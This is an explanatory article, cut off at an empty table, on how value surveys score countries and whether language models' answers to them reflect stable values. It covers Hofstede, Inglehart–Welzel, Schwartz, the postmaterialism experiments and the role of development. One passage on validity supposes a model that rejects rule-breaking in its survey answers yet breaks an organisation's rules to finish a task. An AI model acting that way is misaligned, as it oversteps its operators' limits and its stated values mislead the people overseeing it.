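# Whether Language Models' Answers to Value Surveys Reflect Stable Values

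## How value surveys turn answers into scores for countries

Value surveys are sets of short questions about subjects such as religion, work, family and trust. Researchers use the answers to infer what a person or, more often, a whole country considers important. The best known is the World Values Survey (WVS), a series of national surveys that social scientists have run since 1981 in almost 100 countries. In the 2020s researchers began to put such questions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and to treat the answers as evidence of what a model values or whose values it reflects. How strong that evidence is depends on what the questions measure when people answer them, and on whether a model's answers stay the same when researchers change how they ask.

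One WVS question asks, "How important is God in your life?" *Inglehart's values*, a list of survey items from the Institute for Futures Studies, gives the answer scale as 1 (not at all important) to 10 (very important). If a woman in Manila answers 9, an interviewer may reasonably suppose that religion affects how she spends her Sundays and what she teaches her children, and could check by asking her more questions or observing her. An average of 5 across a thousand interviews describes a population but may fit nobody in it, since a country where half the people answer 1 and half answer 9 has the same average as one where everybody answers 5. If a language model answers 5, the question no longer has its ordinary meaning, because the model has no weekly routine or children for religion to affect. Its answer may come from patterns in its training text, later training in how an assistant should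 handle sensitive subjects, a role assigned by the prompt, or the order of the options. It may also come from a stable priority inside the model, but the answer alone is not enough to distinguish this from the other explanations.

Here, a *value* is a lasting, general priority that guides many choices. An *attitude* is a favourable or unfavourable view of one thing, such as abortion or a strict boss. An *answer* is what somebody ticks on one occasion. A man who values security may dislike short-term contracts (an attitude) and tick "very important" beside "security of employment" (an answer). But a man who cared little for security a year ago may tick the same box after losing his job last month. The researcher sees only the tick and has to infer what lies behind it. Geert Hofstede, the Dutch scholar who founded one of the main traditions of cross-national value research, acknowledged this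 in *The concept of culture*, an essay for BBVA OpenMind. He writes that people learn values as small children and often hold them unconsciously, so outsiders can only infer them from how people act, including how they fill in questionnaires, "although their answers should not always be taken literally".

### The World Values Survey and its map

The WVS grew out of the European Values Study of 1981, and researchers now often merge the two into one dataset, the Integrated Values Survey. National teams interview a representative sample of adults in each country, in waves five to ten years apart. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten items from this long questionnaire to draw a chart of countries, the Inglehart–Welzel map.

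Five of the ten items concern tradition and authority. One is the question about God. The others are whether abortion can be justified (on a scale from never to always), how proud respondents are of their nationality, whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing, and an index of the qualities that children should learn. In the index, obedience and religious faith count in one direction, and independence and determination count in the other. The remaining five items concern security, tolerance and participation. They are whether homosexuality can be justified, how happy respondents are, whether most people can be trusted, whether respondents have signed a petition or would sign one, and Inglehart's postmaterialism battery, in which respondents choose the two most important of four national goals.

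The computation starts by averaging each item within each country. The resulting table has one row per country and ten columns, with no data on individual respondents. The columns overlap. Countries with a high average for God tend to have high national pride and low acceptance of abortion, so one number per country could summarize much of the information in those three columns. Principal component analysis is a systematic way to find such a number. The analyst puts the ten columns on a common scale and finds the ten weights that make the weighted sum of the columns vary as much as possible across countries. The overall size of the weights is fixed, because otherwise the spread could grow without limit. The resulting weighted sum is the first component. The second component is the weighted sum that captures as much as possible of the remaining variation while being uncorrelated with the first.

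The University of Denver's *World Value Survey Data* records one more step, a varimax rotation. The analyst turns the two axes around their common origin until each item counts heavily on one of them and little on the other, which makes the axes easier to name. Inglehart and Welzel interpreted the vertical axis as "traditional versus secular-rational values" and the horizontal one as "survival versus self-expression values". The rotation does not change how much of the variation the two axes capture together, so the statistics alone give no reason to prefer this pair of directions to another pair in the same plane.

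According to Inglehart and Welzel, the two axes explain more than 70 percent of the cross-national variance in the ten items. A country's two coordinates are therefore enough to reconstruct most of the differences between its ten averages and those of other countries. The figure covers only these ten items, not all the ways in which countries' values differ, and it does not measure how much people within a country differ. It also depends on which items are analysed. *Exploring the Unknown* (2011) reports that when Inglehart analysed more than twenty variables in 1997, two dimensions accounted for over half of the variance. The same paper describes a replication in which the surveys of 1995–1998, which included 23 countries not covered in 1990–1991, produced the same two dimensions. According to the World Values Survey association, countries have kept their positions relative to one another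 since the early 1980s, even though the scores of populations that grew richer and better educated have moved towards the secular and self-expressive corner of the map.

### Hofstede's module, with one score worked by hand

Hofstede started from more than 100,000 questionnaires that IBM employees had filled in across 40 countries. His Values Survey Module (VSM) is a short questionnaire that lets other researchers repeat the comparison. The 2013 version has 24 questions about values, each with five possible answers, and six about the respondent's background. It uses four of the value questions to score each of six dimensions: power distance (how far people accept that power is unequal), individualism, masculinity, uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence. In an individualist society, as Hofstede defines it, ties are loose and people look after themselves and their immediate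 families. In a collectivist one, people belong from birth to groups that protect them in return for loyalty.

The individualism score is calculated from four questions, none of which mentions individualism. Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013) has respondents imagine an ideal job and rate how important certain features would be, from 1 ("of utmost importance") to 5 ("of very little or no importance"). The means in the table are invented for illustration.

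| Item | Feature of the ideal job | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| 01 | enough time for personal or home life | 1.8 |
| 04 | security of employment | 2.0 |
| 06 | interesting work | 1.9 |
| 09 | a job that family and friends respect | 2.4 |

The formula, which *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (2024) reprints, combines the four country means:

Individualism = 35 × (m04 − m01) + 35 × (m09 − m06) + C

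With the means above, the first term is 35 × 0.2 = 7 and the second is 35 × 0.5 = 17.5, which gives 24.5 before adding the constant C. Because a low number stands for high importance, the score rises when people care more about free time and interesting work than about security and the respect of relatives. Because the formula uses differences between means, the score does not change if respondents in one country rate all four items as more important by the same amount. Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, took their scoring from the VSM manual and also gave all four items a weight of 35, with items 01 and 06 reversed. Formulas in papers on language models sometimes differ. For the second half of the masculinity score, *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning* (2025) prints a weight of 25 where *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* has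 35, so scores from different papers are not always on the same scale.

The weights are large because averages over hundreds of people differ by only fractions of a point, and the weights stretch these differences to a range of about 100. The published individualism scores are 91 for the United States and 20 for China, a gap of 71 points, which corresponds to roughly two scale points in total, spread over four items. When the score is computed from a single respondent, a one-step change on one item moves it by 35 points, about half the gap between the two countries. The same applies to a language model that always gives the same whole number for an item, because its average is just that one answer.

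Researchers choose the constant C themselves to bring their own study's scores into a convenient range. *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023), for instance, sets it to 0. The constants behind Hofstede's published country scores are not public, so Asseri and Asseri (2026) conclude in *Calibrated to Whom?* that the distance between a model's score and a country's published score has no definite size. A model's raw score of 24.5 can't be called close to China's 20 or far from America's 91. Two scores from the same study can still be compared, because subtracting one from the other cancels the constant.

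The two groups must also be alike in everything except nationality. Hofstede (2013), in *Replicating and Extending Cross-National Value Studies*, criticized a study that did not meet this condition. Two researchers had given an Arabic version of the VSM to 329 students from seven Arab societies at the University of Sharjah, and were surprised that the averages did not match Hofstede's scores for the Arab region. Those scores came from 79 IBM employees in the late 1960s and another 62 in the early 1970s. Hofstede objected that students in one decade cannot be compared with office staff in another, and that only a match would have been surprising. He thought the comparison among the seven groups of students was more or less valid. New studies, he wrote, usually reproduce the differences between countries but should not be expected to reproduce the published numbers. The conditions of use on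 Geert Hofstede's *Values Survey Module* page also rule out comparing individuals, or studying a single group without a matched group. A study that scores one language model and looks up the nearest country in Hofstede's table breaks both rules.

### Schwartz's portraits

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz designed his Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) for individuals. Each item describes a person in a sentence or two, such as someone who likes to do things in her own original way or who wants to be rich. The respondent marks how similar she is to that person, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". The original version has 40 of these portraits, several for each of ten values. The researcher averages the respondent's ratings for each value and usually subtracts her average over all portraits, since some people rate themselves as similar to nearly everyone. The resulting score measures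 the value's priority, which is how much more the respondent identifies with portraits of security, for example, than with portraits in general.

Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle, in this order: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence, and universalism. Neighbouring values share a motive, so power and achievement both concern social superiority, and conformity and tradition both involve subordinating oneself to others' expectations. Values on opposite sides conflict, as the pursuit of power does with universalism, the concern for the welfare of all people and of nature. The circle has two broad contrasts, openness to change against conservation and self-enhancement against self-transcendence.

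If the circle is right, people who score high on one value should tend to score fairly high on its neighbours and low on the values across from it. Schwartz and others have found roughly this pattern in more than 80 countries. Researchers can run the same check on language models. If scores for opposite values, such as power and universalism, rose together over many models or many simulated respondents, researchers could doubt that the portraits measure the same thing in models as in people, whatever the individual scores were. Researchers first need to adapt some of the wording for models. *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, for example, replaces the instruction to put an X in a box with one to select an option.

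### Why a country's score need not describe its people

Unlike the PVQ's dimensions, those of the map and the VSM primarily describe differences between countries, not between individuals. Hofstede first tried to analyse the IBM questionnaires person by person, and "after a long struggle" found that the data made far more sense when he compared countries' mean answers. In the BBVA OpenMind essay, he warns that questions whose national averages correlate strongly usually do not correlate across individuals, and may even correlate in the opposite direction.

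A small invented example shows how this can happen. In country A, three people rate job security and a respected job as follows: 1 and 3, 2 and 2, 3 and 1. In country B the pairs are 3 and 5, 4 and 4, 5 and 3. The averages are 2 and 2 in country A and 4 and 4 in country B, so the two items are perfectly correlated across countries. Within each country, though, the person who cares most about security cares least about respect. A researcher who had only the averages would combine security and respect into one dimension. That dimension would correctly describe how A differs from B but misdescribe the four people who rated the two items differently.

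Sociologists call drawing conclusions about a group's members from data about the group the ecological fallacy. Likewise, according to Hofstede's website, visitors can compute their own VSM scores, but the scores "do not reveal your culture". The difficulty is at least as great for a language model. Anyone can put a model's four answers into the individualism formula and get a number, but the formula groups those questions because of how their national averages are supposed to vary together. Whether a model's answers vary together in the same way has to be tested. Statisticians study this question under the name of measurement invariance, the condition that items relate to the underlying trait in the same way in every group.

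### How researchers put an item to a model

A researcher who gives a value survey to a language model has to make several decisions that the survey's designers never had to think about, because they wrote it for people filling in a questionnaire by hand.

Researchers first decide what text to put around the question. Most chat models accept a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation. Some researchers leave it empty or use it only to fix the format ("reply with a number"), and treat the result as the model's default. Others write a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a particular kind of person. Asseri and Asseri had a model answer the 24 VSM questions both without a persona and with several personas, including a young woman from Saudi Arabia and a young woman from the United States. They also rewrote the items as full questions, because the printed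 form uses fragments such as "have sufficient time for your personal or home life". The answer options follow the question, usually as a numbered list. Some researchers use a forced choice, a format with no neutral or "no preference" option.

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then draws one. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the draw. Suppose that after the VSM question on job security a model gives a probability of 60 percent to the token "2" and 40 percent to "3". At temperature 1 the software draws in these proportions, so a hundred repetitions yield about sixty 2s and forty 3s. As the temperature falls towards 0, the software draws "2" more often, and at 0 the model answers "2" practically every time. A hundred identical answers at temperature 0 are therefore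 weak evidence of a firm preference, because the model would give them whether it favoured "2" slightly or strongly.

The researcher must also turn the model's output back into a number. One way is to read the text. This works when the model prints "2", but less well when it prints a paragraph about how people differ on the question, or declines to answer because it is an AI. A person or another program then has to assign the text to an option or count it as missing. The other way is to use the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens "1" to "5", where the developer makes these available. Multiplying each option by its probability and adding the results gives an expected answer. In the example, this is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4, while the printed answer at temperature 0 is 2. If this is item 04 in the individualism formula, the choice between the two methods alone shifts the score by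 14 points.

Asseri and Asseri used JEV, a model that TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. JEV returns a probability for every option without generating text, so they had no sentences to interpret. They compared the model's scores only with one another to avoid the unknown constant. In English, the Saudi personas scored 73.6 points below the American ones on individualism; the difference in Hofstede's published scores is 66. This is an unusually clean use of the VSM on a model, but it measures how the model portrays two nationalities, not how it answers when nobody tells it whom to portray.

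### Reliability, validity and four senses of "stable"

Survey researchers judge an instrument by its reliability and validity. Reliability is the degree to which repeated or equivalent measurements give the same result. Validity is the degree to which the instrument measures what it is supposed to measure. A thermometer in direct sunlight may be reliable, showing the same reading every day at noon, without being a valid measure of air temperature.

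The VSM does poorly on both counts in the largest test of its current version. Gerlach and Eriksson had 22,863 people in 57 countries, most of them students, answer the questions for three of the six dimensions. They computed Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when the items of a scale rise and fall together and which researchers usually want above 0.70. Across countries it was 0.04 for individualism, 0.31 for indulgence and −0.71 for power distance. Using a more uniform subsample of young female students hardly helped (0.13 for individualism). The new individualism scores correlated at only 0.23 with the published ones. Hofstede had answered an earlier criticism of this kind by arguing that the country scores predict many other things well, so the scale behind them must be reliable, and that badly matched samples could explain the low figures. But the published scores come mainly from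 the IBM surveys and a different set of questions, so his defence supports those scores better than it supports the new questionnaire. There is other support for the published scores in the online supplementary materials for *Individualism-Collectivism*, a paper that revises Hofstede's dimension, where five separate measures of countries' individualism correlate with one another at between 0.70 and 0.92 over 37 countries. Countries do seem to differ in something that several instruments measure, but the four job questions of 2013, which researchers now put to language models, measure it poorly.

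When a study reports that a model's values are stable, "stable" can mean at least four things. The weakest is that the model gives the same answer when it is sent the same prompt again. Over 30 repetitions, JEV's answers had an intraclass correlation of 0.997, which means that nearly all the variation was between different prompts rather than between repetitions of the same one.

Stability across equivalent wordings is a stricter requirement than repeatability. The answer must stay the same under a paraphrase, a reordering of the options or a change of format that would make no difference to a reasonable person. The same model was less stable by this measure, despite a repeatability of 0.997. Asseri and Asseri scored its answers without a persona on a scale from 0 (its American personas) to 1 (its Saudi personas). In Arabic, the score was 0.06 under the request format that TypeSafe recommends,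 but 0.53 when the prompt referred to a survey respondent in the third person and asked which answer that respondent would choose. The second prompt arguably poses a different question, and in the other 15 combinations of format and language the answers without a persona stayed closer to the American side.

Both of these are part of reliability. Stability across situations is closer to the definition of a value, because a priority that guides many choices should appear in more than one setting, language or role. A model can have stable values and still change some of its answers. If it answers differently after being told to play a Saudi grandmother, it has followed the prompt, so the useful comparison is between settings that give the model no reason to change its priorities.

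The last sense, agreement between answers and conduct, is a matter of validity. Hofstede counted more than 400 significant correlations between his first five dimensions and outside data. Individualism, for example, correlates with faster walking, weaker family ties and national wealth. The correlation with wealth may mean that the score predicts well or that it partly measures prosperity. For a model, the outside data have to come from how it behaves when given work. Item 24 of the VSM is about whether an employee may break an organisation's rules when that seems to be in the organisation's interest. A model can reject this in every repetition, paraphrase and language, and still break a rule to finish a task when it has access to a company's files and a deadline in its instructions.

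## Experiments and time series on whether answers follow the economy of the moment

Hofstede's individualism scores may partly measure prosperity. Political scientists argued for years about whether economic conditions also drive answers to Inglehart's postmaterialism battery, one of the items behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. The Euro-Barometer, a twice-yearly survey of European Community countries, regularly included the battery from the mid-1970s, so researchers could follow the answers through years of high inflation and then high unemployment.

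### Four goals and two hypotheses

The battery asks what the country's goals should be for the next ten or fifteen years and offers four:

- maintaining order in the nation
- giving the people more say in important government decisions
- fighting rising prices
- protecting freedom of speech

Respondents choose the most important goal and then the second most important. Those who choose order and prices, whichever comes first, count as materialists, and those who choose more say and free speech count as postmaterialists. The other four possible pairs count as "mixed". Researchers often summarize a country by its balance, the percentage of postmaterialists minus the percentage of materialists.

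Inglehart set out the theory behind the battery in *The Silent Revolution in Europe* (1971). His scarcity hypothesis is that people prioritise their most important unmet need and pay little attention to needs they have already met. His socialisation hypothesis is that they tend to keep the priorities of their formative years for life. Together these imply that a woman who grew up during the Depression will still choose order and stable prices after she has become comfortable, and that her granddaughter, raised in postwar prosperity, will still choose free speech during a recession. A country's mix of priorities should therefore shift slowly, mainly because younger generations replace older ones.

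The scarcity hypothesis also allows some response to present conditions, and Inglehart accepted that high inflation makes people choose the goal of fighting rising prices more often. Answers that move with the economy therefore don't refute the theory. A test of it has to check whether conditions in youth have a lasting effect, and whether people become more materialist, as the theory predicts, when their security falls.

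### The missing statement about jobs

Clarke and Dutt (1991), in *Measuring Value Change in Western Industrialized Societies*, pointed out that the battery mentions prices but not unemployment. In much of Western Europe, inflation fell in the early 1980s while unemployment rose. Suppose a factory worker chose order and prices in 1979, when inflation worried him most. By 1983 he is afraid of losing his job, but the list has no goal about jobs. He keeps order, replaces prices with "more say", and moves from materialist to mixed. A colleague who chose prices and more say in 1979 might replace prices with free speech and become a postmaterialist, though neither man feels more secure than before. Any respondent who drops prices can only be classed as mixed or postmaterialist, because the materialist pair is order and prices.

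Clarke and Dutt analysed Euro-Barometer series for 1976–86 and found the index very sensitive to short-term economic changes. They concluded that the missing statement explained much of the apparent growth of postmaterialism after 1980 in several countries. Repeated interviews with the same people in three countries supported this conclusion. In a later analysis of eight West European countries over 1976–92, Clarke, Dutt and Jonathan Rapkin found that higher unemployment went with more postmaterialists and fewer materialists. If the battery measured what Inglehart said it did, higher unemployment would have made people less concerned with economic security.

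The national series could not settle the matter. *The Effect of Economic Priorities on the Measurement of Value Change* (Clarke, Kornberg and colleagues, 1999) describes how Inglehart and two co-authors added a steady upward trend to the regression, to represent the replacement of generations, and found that the link with unemployment disappeared. The critics replied that over so few years the trend was nearly indistinguishable from the rise in unemployment and the fall in inflation. A regression cannot easily separate the effects of suspected causes that all change at the same time, and further surveys would have added only two data points a year.

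### Swapping one statement in Canada and Germany

Clarke and colleagues ran experiments instead. In February 1996 they mailed a questionnaire to Canadians who had taken part in surveys around the 1995 Quebec referendum. A random half received the standard battery, and the other half received the same battery with "creating more jobs" in place of "fighting rising prices". About 700 people answered each version, a response rate of 65 percent. Inflation in Canada was then 1.6 percent and unemployment 9.7 percent. When asked separately how much various issues concerned them, respondents rated unemployment 88 out of 100 on average and inflation 74.

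In the first group, 15 percent named prices as the most important goal, while 52 percent of the second group named jobs. German researchers ran the same experiment in face-to-face interviews in 1996 and 1997, with about 2,000 people in western Germany each year and smaller samples in the east. Their alternative statement was about fighting rising unemployment. The table gives percentages of respondents, with the balance in percentage points. For 1997, it uses the version respondents heard first.

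| Sample | Materialist: prices version | Materialist: jobs version | Postmaterialist: prices version | Postmaterialist: jobs version | Balance: prices version | Balance: jobs version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 1996 | 25 | 38 | 17 | 11 | −8 | −27 |
| Western Germany, 1996 | 30 | 42 | 16 | 7 | −14 | −35 |
| Eastern Germany, 1996 | 35 | 53 | 11 | 2 | −24 | −51 |
| Western Germany, 1997 | 26 | 43 | 17 | 6 | −9 | −37 |
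| Eastern Germany, 1997 | 31 | 52 | 9 | 2 | −22 | −50 |

Replacing one of the four statements moved the balance by 19 to 28 points. Respondents were randomly assigned to a version, so a difference in values between the groups is not a plausible explanation. The Canadian answers also fit the proposed mechanism fairly well. Among people more worried about unemployment than inflation, 19 percent came out as materialists on the prices version and 44 percent on the jobs version. The answers of the few who worried more about inflation fit less well. The jobs version also produced more materialists among them, 40 percent against 28 percent on the prices version, although it lacked the goal about prices that the mechanism predicts they would choose. With only about 80 people in each of these groups, that difference could easily be chance.

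In 1997 the German interviewers also asked the same people both versions at different points in one interview. On average, 34 percent changed type. Of the western Germans who were postmaterialists on the prices version, 69 percent were mixed or materialist on the jobs version. Some of this change must be ordinary inconsistency, but how much is unknown because nobody answered the same version twice. Still, the changes were mostly in one direction, with western Germans giving more materialist answers to the jobs version whichever version came first. Their balance went from −9 to −38 in the group that began with the prices version, and from −37 to −17 in the group that began with the jobs version.

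These results give less support to Clarke and colleagues' conclusion that much of the value shift since the early 1980s was an artefact. Their experiments all took place when unemployment was high and inflation low. They show that the proportion of materialists depends on which economic goal is on the list, but a goal about jobs might have attracted more people than one about prices in any decade. In that case, listing jobs instead of prices would have lowered the balance without changing its trend. The choice of goal can explain the trend only if the gap between the two versions widened as unemployment replaced inflation as the main worry. That is quite likely, given how answers varied with people's worries, but showing it would require the same experiment from the 1970s.

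The balance can also be a misleading measure of a trend. If materialists fall from 20 to 10 percent of a population and postmaterialists from 30 to 25, the balance rises from 10 to 15 even though the share of postmaterialists has fallen. In the eight West European countries between 1976 and 1992, about a quarter of the year-to-year changes in the balance gave the wrong direction of change for one of the two groups.

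### The economy of childhood and the economy of the interview

The experiments did not test the socialisation hypothesis, but Duch and Taylor (1993) did in *Postmaterialism and the Economic Condition*, using Euro-Barometer surveys from eight countries between 1973 and 1984. They grouped respondents by when they were about 11 years old, from the early 1950s to the early 1970s, and matched each group with its country's national income per head and inflation at that time. They then compared these figures, as predictors of postmaterialism, with the state of the economy at the time of the survey and with respondents' age, education, income and urban or rural home.

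Duch and Taylor found that people who had grown up in richer times scored higher on postmaterialism, but the advantage disappeared when they added other variables to the regression. Among 13,039 individuals, education had the largest standardized coefficient, 0.30, so a difference of one standard deviation in education went with a difference of 0.30 standard deviations in the score. The coefficient for inflation at the time of the survey was −0.16. The coefficient for national income in childhood was −0.03, which is close to zero and negative, while Inglehart's theory predicts a positive one. Duch and Taylor also did not find Clarke and Dutt's unemployment effect in the pooled data. Higher unemployment went with more postmaterialism in Germany but less in Belgium and the Netherlands.

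Paul Abramson and Inglehart objected that Duch and Taylor had left out everyone born before the Second World War, including the people with the hardest childhoods. In *A Reply to Abramson and Inglehart's "Education, Security, and Postmaterialism"* (1994), Duch and Taylor explained that comparable economic statistics from before the war were scarce. They had since found some for Italy, the Netherlands, Britain, Denmark and France, and reran the analysis with the older generations included. When they analysed each country separately, national income in childhood did not raise postmaterialism in any of them.

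The dispute over education is harder to resolve. Inglehart treated schooling partly as a sign that a respondent's parents had been well off. Duch and Taylor thought that educated people had simply learned to appreciate free speech and a say in government, two of the four goals on the list. If prosperous parents keep their children in school longer, and school makes them postmaterialists, then holding education constant removes part of the effect that Inglehart predicted. Duch and Taylor had no data on parents' incomes and could not separate the two explanations. The effects of age and early prosperity were also hard to separate in their regression, because incomes in postwar Europe rose so steadily that a person's birth year largely determines both her age at the survey and how rich her country was when she was 11.

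They also used the Soviet Union as a test, but it is a weak one. In a 1990 survey of its European part, generations that had grown up under slower economic growth were more postmaterialist, with a correlation of −0.96. But there were only five age groups, and Soviet growth had declined over the period in which they grew up, so anything that made younger people more postmaterialist would have produced a similar correlation.

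Evidence from more countries suggests that answers reflect present conditions rather than those of childhood. *Postmaterialism in world societies* (1999) examined a longer, twelve-goal version of the battery in 42 societies in the 1990–93 WVS. The goals come in three sets of four, and if a single value shaped all the choices, people who chose materialist goals in one set should have tended to do so in the others. The correlations between the sets were close to what random answers would give, and in three quarters of the countries the sets failed minimum statistical criteria for measuring one dimension. However, the choice of particular goals, such as order or prices, matched the society's social and economic conditions. People could therefore have been responding sensibly to the problems around them without expressing a general priority for material or non-material things.

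### What remains after controlling for inflation

In *Economic security and value change* (1994), Inglehart and Abramson had already reported a statistically significant trend towards postmaterialism in all eight West European countries with long time series, after controlling for both inflation and unemployment. They responded to the experiments in *Measuring Postmaterialism* (1999). They agreed that passing conditions, especially inflation, affect the answers, but found that a substantial shift remained after controlling for inflation. They also found that rising unemployment had partly offset the effect of falling inflation. On their account, the shift happened even though unemployment made people more materialist, as their theory predicts.

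In the same reply, Inglehart and Abramson addressed a separate criticism by Darren Davis and Christian Davenport, that respondents' first and second choices are no more related than chance would produce. They answered that this criticism rests on unwarranted assumptions about a format in which choosing one goal removes it from the list. The German figures give them some support, since they show a weak relationship between the two choices. In the western sample of 1996, 41 percent of those who answered the standard version chose more say or free speech first, and 16 percent chose both goals. So about 39 percent of the people who chose one of these goals first chose the other second, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked at random from the three remaining goals.

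Both sides accept that inflation at the time of the interview lowers the postmaterialism score. The critics also showed, by random assignment, that the numbers of materialists and postmaterialists depend heavily on which economic worry the list includes. A figure such as "17 percent postmaterialist" therefore partly reflects the questionnaire. Inglehart and Abramson made a good case that falling inflation does not explain the whole trend, and the experiments do not contradict this. Their case that the rest of the trend comes from secure childhoods is weaker, because rising education would produce a similar pattern. The effect of unemployment is unresolved. Clarke and his co-authors found that it raised the score, Inglehart and Abramson found that it lowered the score, and Duch and Taylor found that the direction differed between countries.

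Even if Inglehart was right about generations, the battery is a poor measure of any one person's lasting priorities, since a generation's average can stay the same while many of its members' answers change. Duch and Taylor cite a Dutch study by Jan van Deth, who interviewed the same people over five years and found considerable instability in their answers.

### Movement between waves of the World Values Survey

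The postmaterialism battery might be unusually sensitive to the economy, because one of its four goals is about prices. In *The volatility of survey measures of culture and its consequences*, Zanella and Bellani (2024) studied nine measures from other WVS questions that economists had used to represent a country's culture, including trust in other people, obedience as a quality for children to learn, and support for more equal incomes. They followed these measures through six waves of the survey in 85 countries, adjusting for differences in respondents' age, education, health and other characteristics.

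A country's level of trust was typically about 30 percent above or below its average across the survey waves. In a country where 30 percent of people usually say that most people can be trusted, that is about nine percentage points. For four other measures, including obedience and support for equality, the figure was about 20 percent, while for tolerance and the sense of control over one's life it was less than 10 percent. Zanella and Bellani also compared differences over time with differences between countries. A respondent's country accounted for about 12 percent of the variation in individual answers, averaged over the nine measures. Within a single country, the wave accounted for nearly 60 percent as much. For support for equality, the wave mattered slightly more than the country.

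Part of the movement was in a consistent direction. Trust fell by an average of 8.4 percent of its level per wave, and support for equal incomes rose by 9.4 percent. The trends differed between countries, so the rankings also changed widely. This seems to conflict with the World Values Survey association's statement that countries have kept their relative positions since the early 1980s. Both can be true, because the map's axes combine ten items, so movements in single items partly cancel out, and Zanella and Bellani's measures include only some of those items. They did not test whether the economy caused the movement, which could also come from noisy answers or real changes in belief.

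Economists who treat culture as fixed often use such measures to explain why some countries are richer than others. If culture is fixed, a measure taken in 1995 should work about as well as one taken in 2010. Zanella and Bellani checked this on a 2011 study by Yuriy Gorodnichenko and Gérard Roland, which related six WVS measures to output per worker. They kept the same 72 countries but replaced the survey waves of 1981–2004 with those of 2005–2014. Only trust and tolerance remained robustly associated with output. The coefficient for market orientation dropped to zero, and those for equality and concern for the public good changed sign. A researcher using the newer data could therefore have concluded that support for equality goes with higher output rather than lower.

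Trust was the most volatile of the nine measures, but its link with output survived, so volatility alone does not explain which results failed. Zanella and Bellani suspect that the answer scales explain the difference. Trust and tolerance come from yes-or-no questions, whereas the three measures that failed all use scales from 1 to 10, whose steps may not represent equal differences in opinion. Suppose everyone in one country answers 5, while in another half the people answer 1 and half answer 8. The first country has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. But if the step from 7 to 8 represents a much larger difference in opinion than the lower steps, so that an 8 should count as 12, the second country's average rises to 6.5 and it ranks higher. The ranking of countries depended on such assumptions for all seven ten-point questions they tested.

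## Country comparisons that test whether value scores measure development

Richer countries tend to score higher on individualism and self-expression, so differences between countries' scores may reflect development rather than values. *Individualism–Collectivism* (Akaliyski, Vignoles and colleagues, 2025) presents a new individualism index for 102 countries and territories, built from WVS and European Values Study data. According to the paper's online supplement, the new index correlates at 0.80 with national income per head across 57 countries, and Hofstede's published scores correlate at 0.62. If the scores mainly reflect living standards, which a language model doesn't have, a model that scores close to Sweden has given answers typical of a rich country, and this is only weak evidence that it prioritizes individualism.

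According to modernisation theory, economic development changes what people value. A valid measure of values should then correlate with income, so such a correlation does not by itself count against the scores. *Dimensions and Dynamics of National Culture* (Beugelsdijk and Welzel, 2018) gives two reasons for the change. First, people who feel safe begin to want freedom, as in Inglehart's scarcity hypothesis. Second, industrial work requires deference to authority, whereas a service economy depends more on information and communication, which gives people more reason to value autonomy.

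The answers may describe living conditions rather than values. One of the five items on the survival–self-expression axis asks how happy respondents are. If higher incomes make people happier, a country's self-expression score rises even if nobody's priorities change. Something else, such as good schools, may also raise both incomes and scores, or individualism itself may help countries grow rich. Any of these would produce the same correlation between incomes and scores.

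Other evidence can help to show whether a score measures values or only income. If it only measured income, equally rich countries would have about the same score, and the score would predict nothing once researchers controlled for income. Old and young people live in the same national economy, so large differences between generations would suggest that present conditions do not fully determine the answers. The wording of the items also shows whether they are about priorities or circumstances.

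### A development factor in 33 studies

Development is linked to many cultural traits besides individualism and self-expression. In *A Test of the Reproducibility of the Clustering of Cultural Variables*, Fog (2021) applied factor analysis to country scores published by other researchers. This method looks for a few factors that can account for the correlations among many variables. The same two factors appeared in independent sets of variables. The first, which he calls a superfactor, combines development and modernisation with collectivism, conservatism, "tightness" (strict norms and little tolerance for breaking them) and "regality" (a preference for strong leaders and discipline in a society that feels threatened). The second combines several features of East Asian cultures, and possibly also differences in how people use answer scales.

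*Two-Dimensional Models of Cultural Differences* (Fog, 2023) repeated the analysis with 92 variables from 33 studies, covering 125 countries. The first factor accounted for 34 percent of the variance and ran from poor and war-torn countries to the welfare states of northern Europe. The second accounted for 15 percent and ran from East Asia to Latin America.

Fog thinks that rotation had hidden how similar the earlier studies were. On the Inglehart–Welzel map, for example, countries that grow richer tend to move towards the secular and self-expressive corner, so development runs diagonally across both axes. Fog left his factors unrotated, which puts development on a single axis. Welzel, who drew the map with Inglehart, has come to a similar view, writing with Beugelsdijk that the items behind the map yield two dimensions only if the analyst specifies two, because the traditional end of one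 axis largely coincides with the survival end of the other.

Factor analysis uses only correlations, so it would give the same first factor whether development had changed people's values or people were describing their circumstances. Fog's results do show that a link across countries between, say, collectivism and obedience may exist because development affects both. Development is still far from the only pattern in the scores. His two factors together leave about half the variance unexplained, although some of that must be measurement error.

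### What remains after controlling for income

The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in one variable that its linear relation with the other explains. Across the 57 countries, income explains 64 percent of the variation in the new individualism index (0.80 × 0.80) and 38 percent of the variation in Hofstede's scores. These shares depend on which countries are in the sample. The new index's correlation with income is 0.69 across 93 countries (48 percent of the variation) and 0.86 across 52 countries (74 percent). Income therefore leaves about a quarter to a half of the variation in the new index unexplained.

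Some of this remainder could be error. If it is more than error, it should correlate with other things, and the supplement's correlations for the 52 countries make it possible to check. The partial correlation between a score *x* and another variable *y*, controlling for income *z*, is

(r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²) × (1 − r_yz²))

The partial correlation is the correlation between what is left of *x* and *y* after predicting each from income. For example, the new index correlates at 0.85 with how far a country had Western family patterns in 1850, and income correlates at 0.86 with the index and at 0.77 with those patterns. The numerator is 0.85 − 0.86 × 0.77, or about 0.19, and the denominator is about 0.33, so the partial correlation is 0.58. The table shows the supplement's correlations next to partial correlations calculated from them this way.

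| Variable | New index | New index, controlling for income | Hofstede's scores | Hofstede's scores, controlling for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
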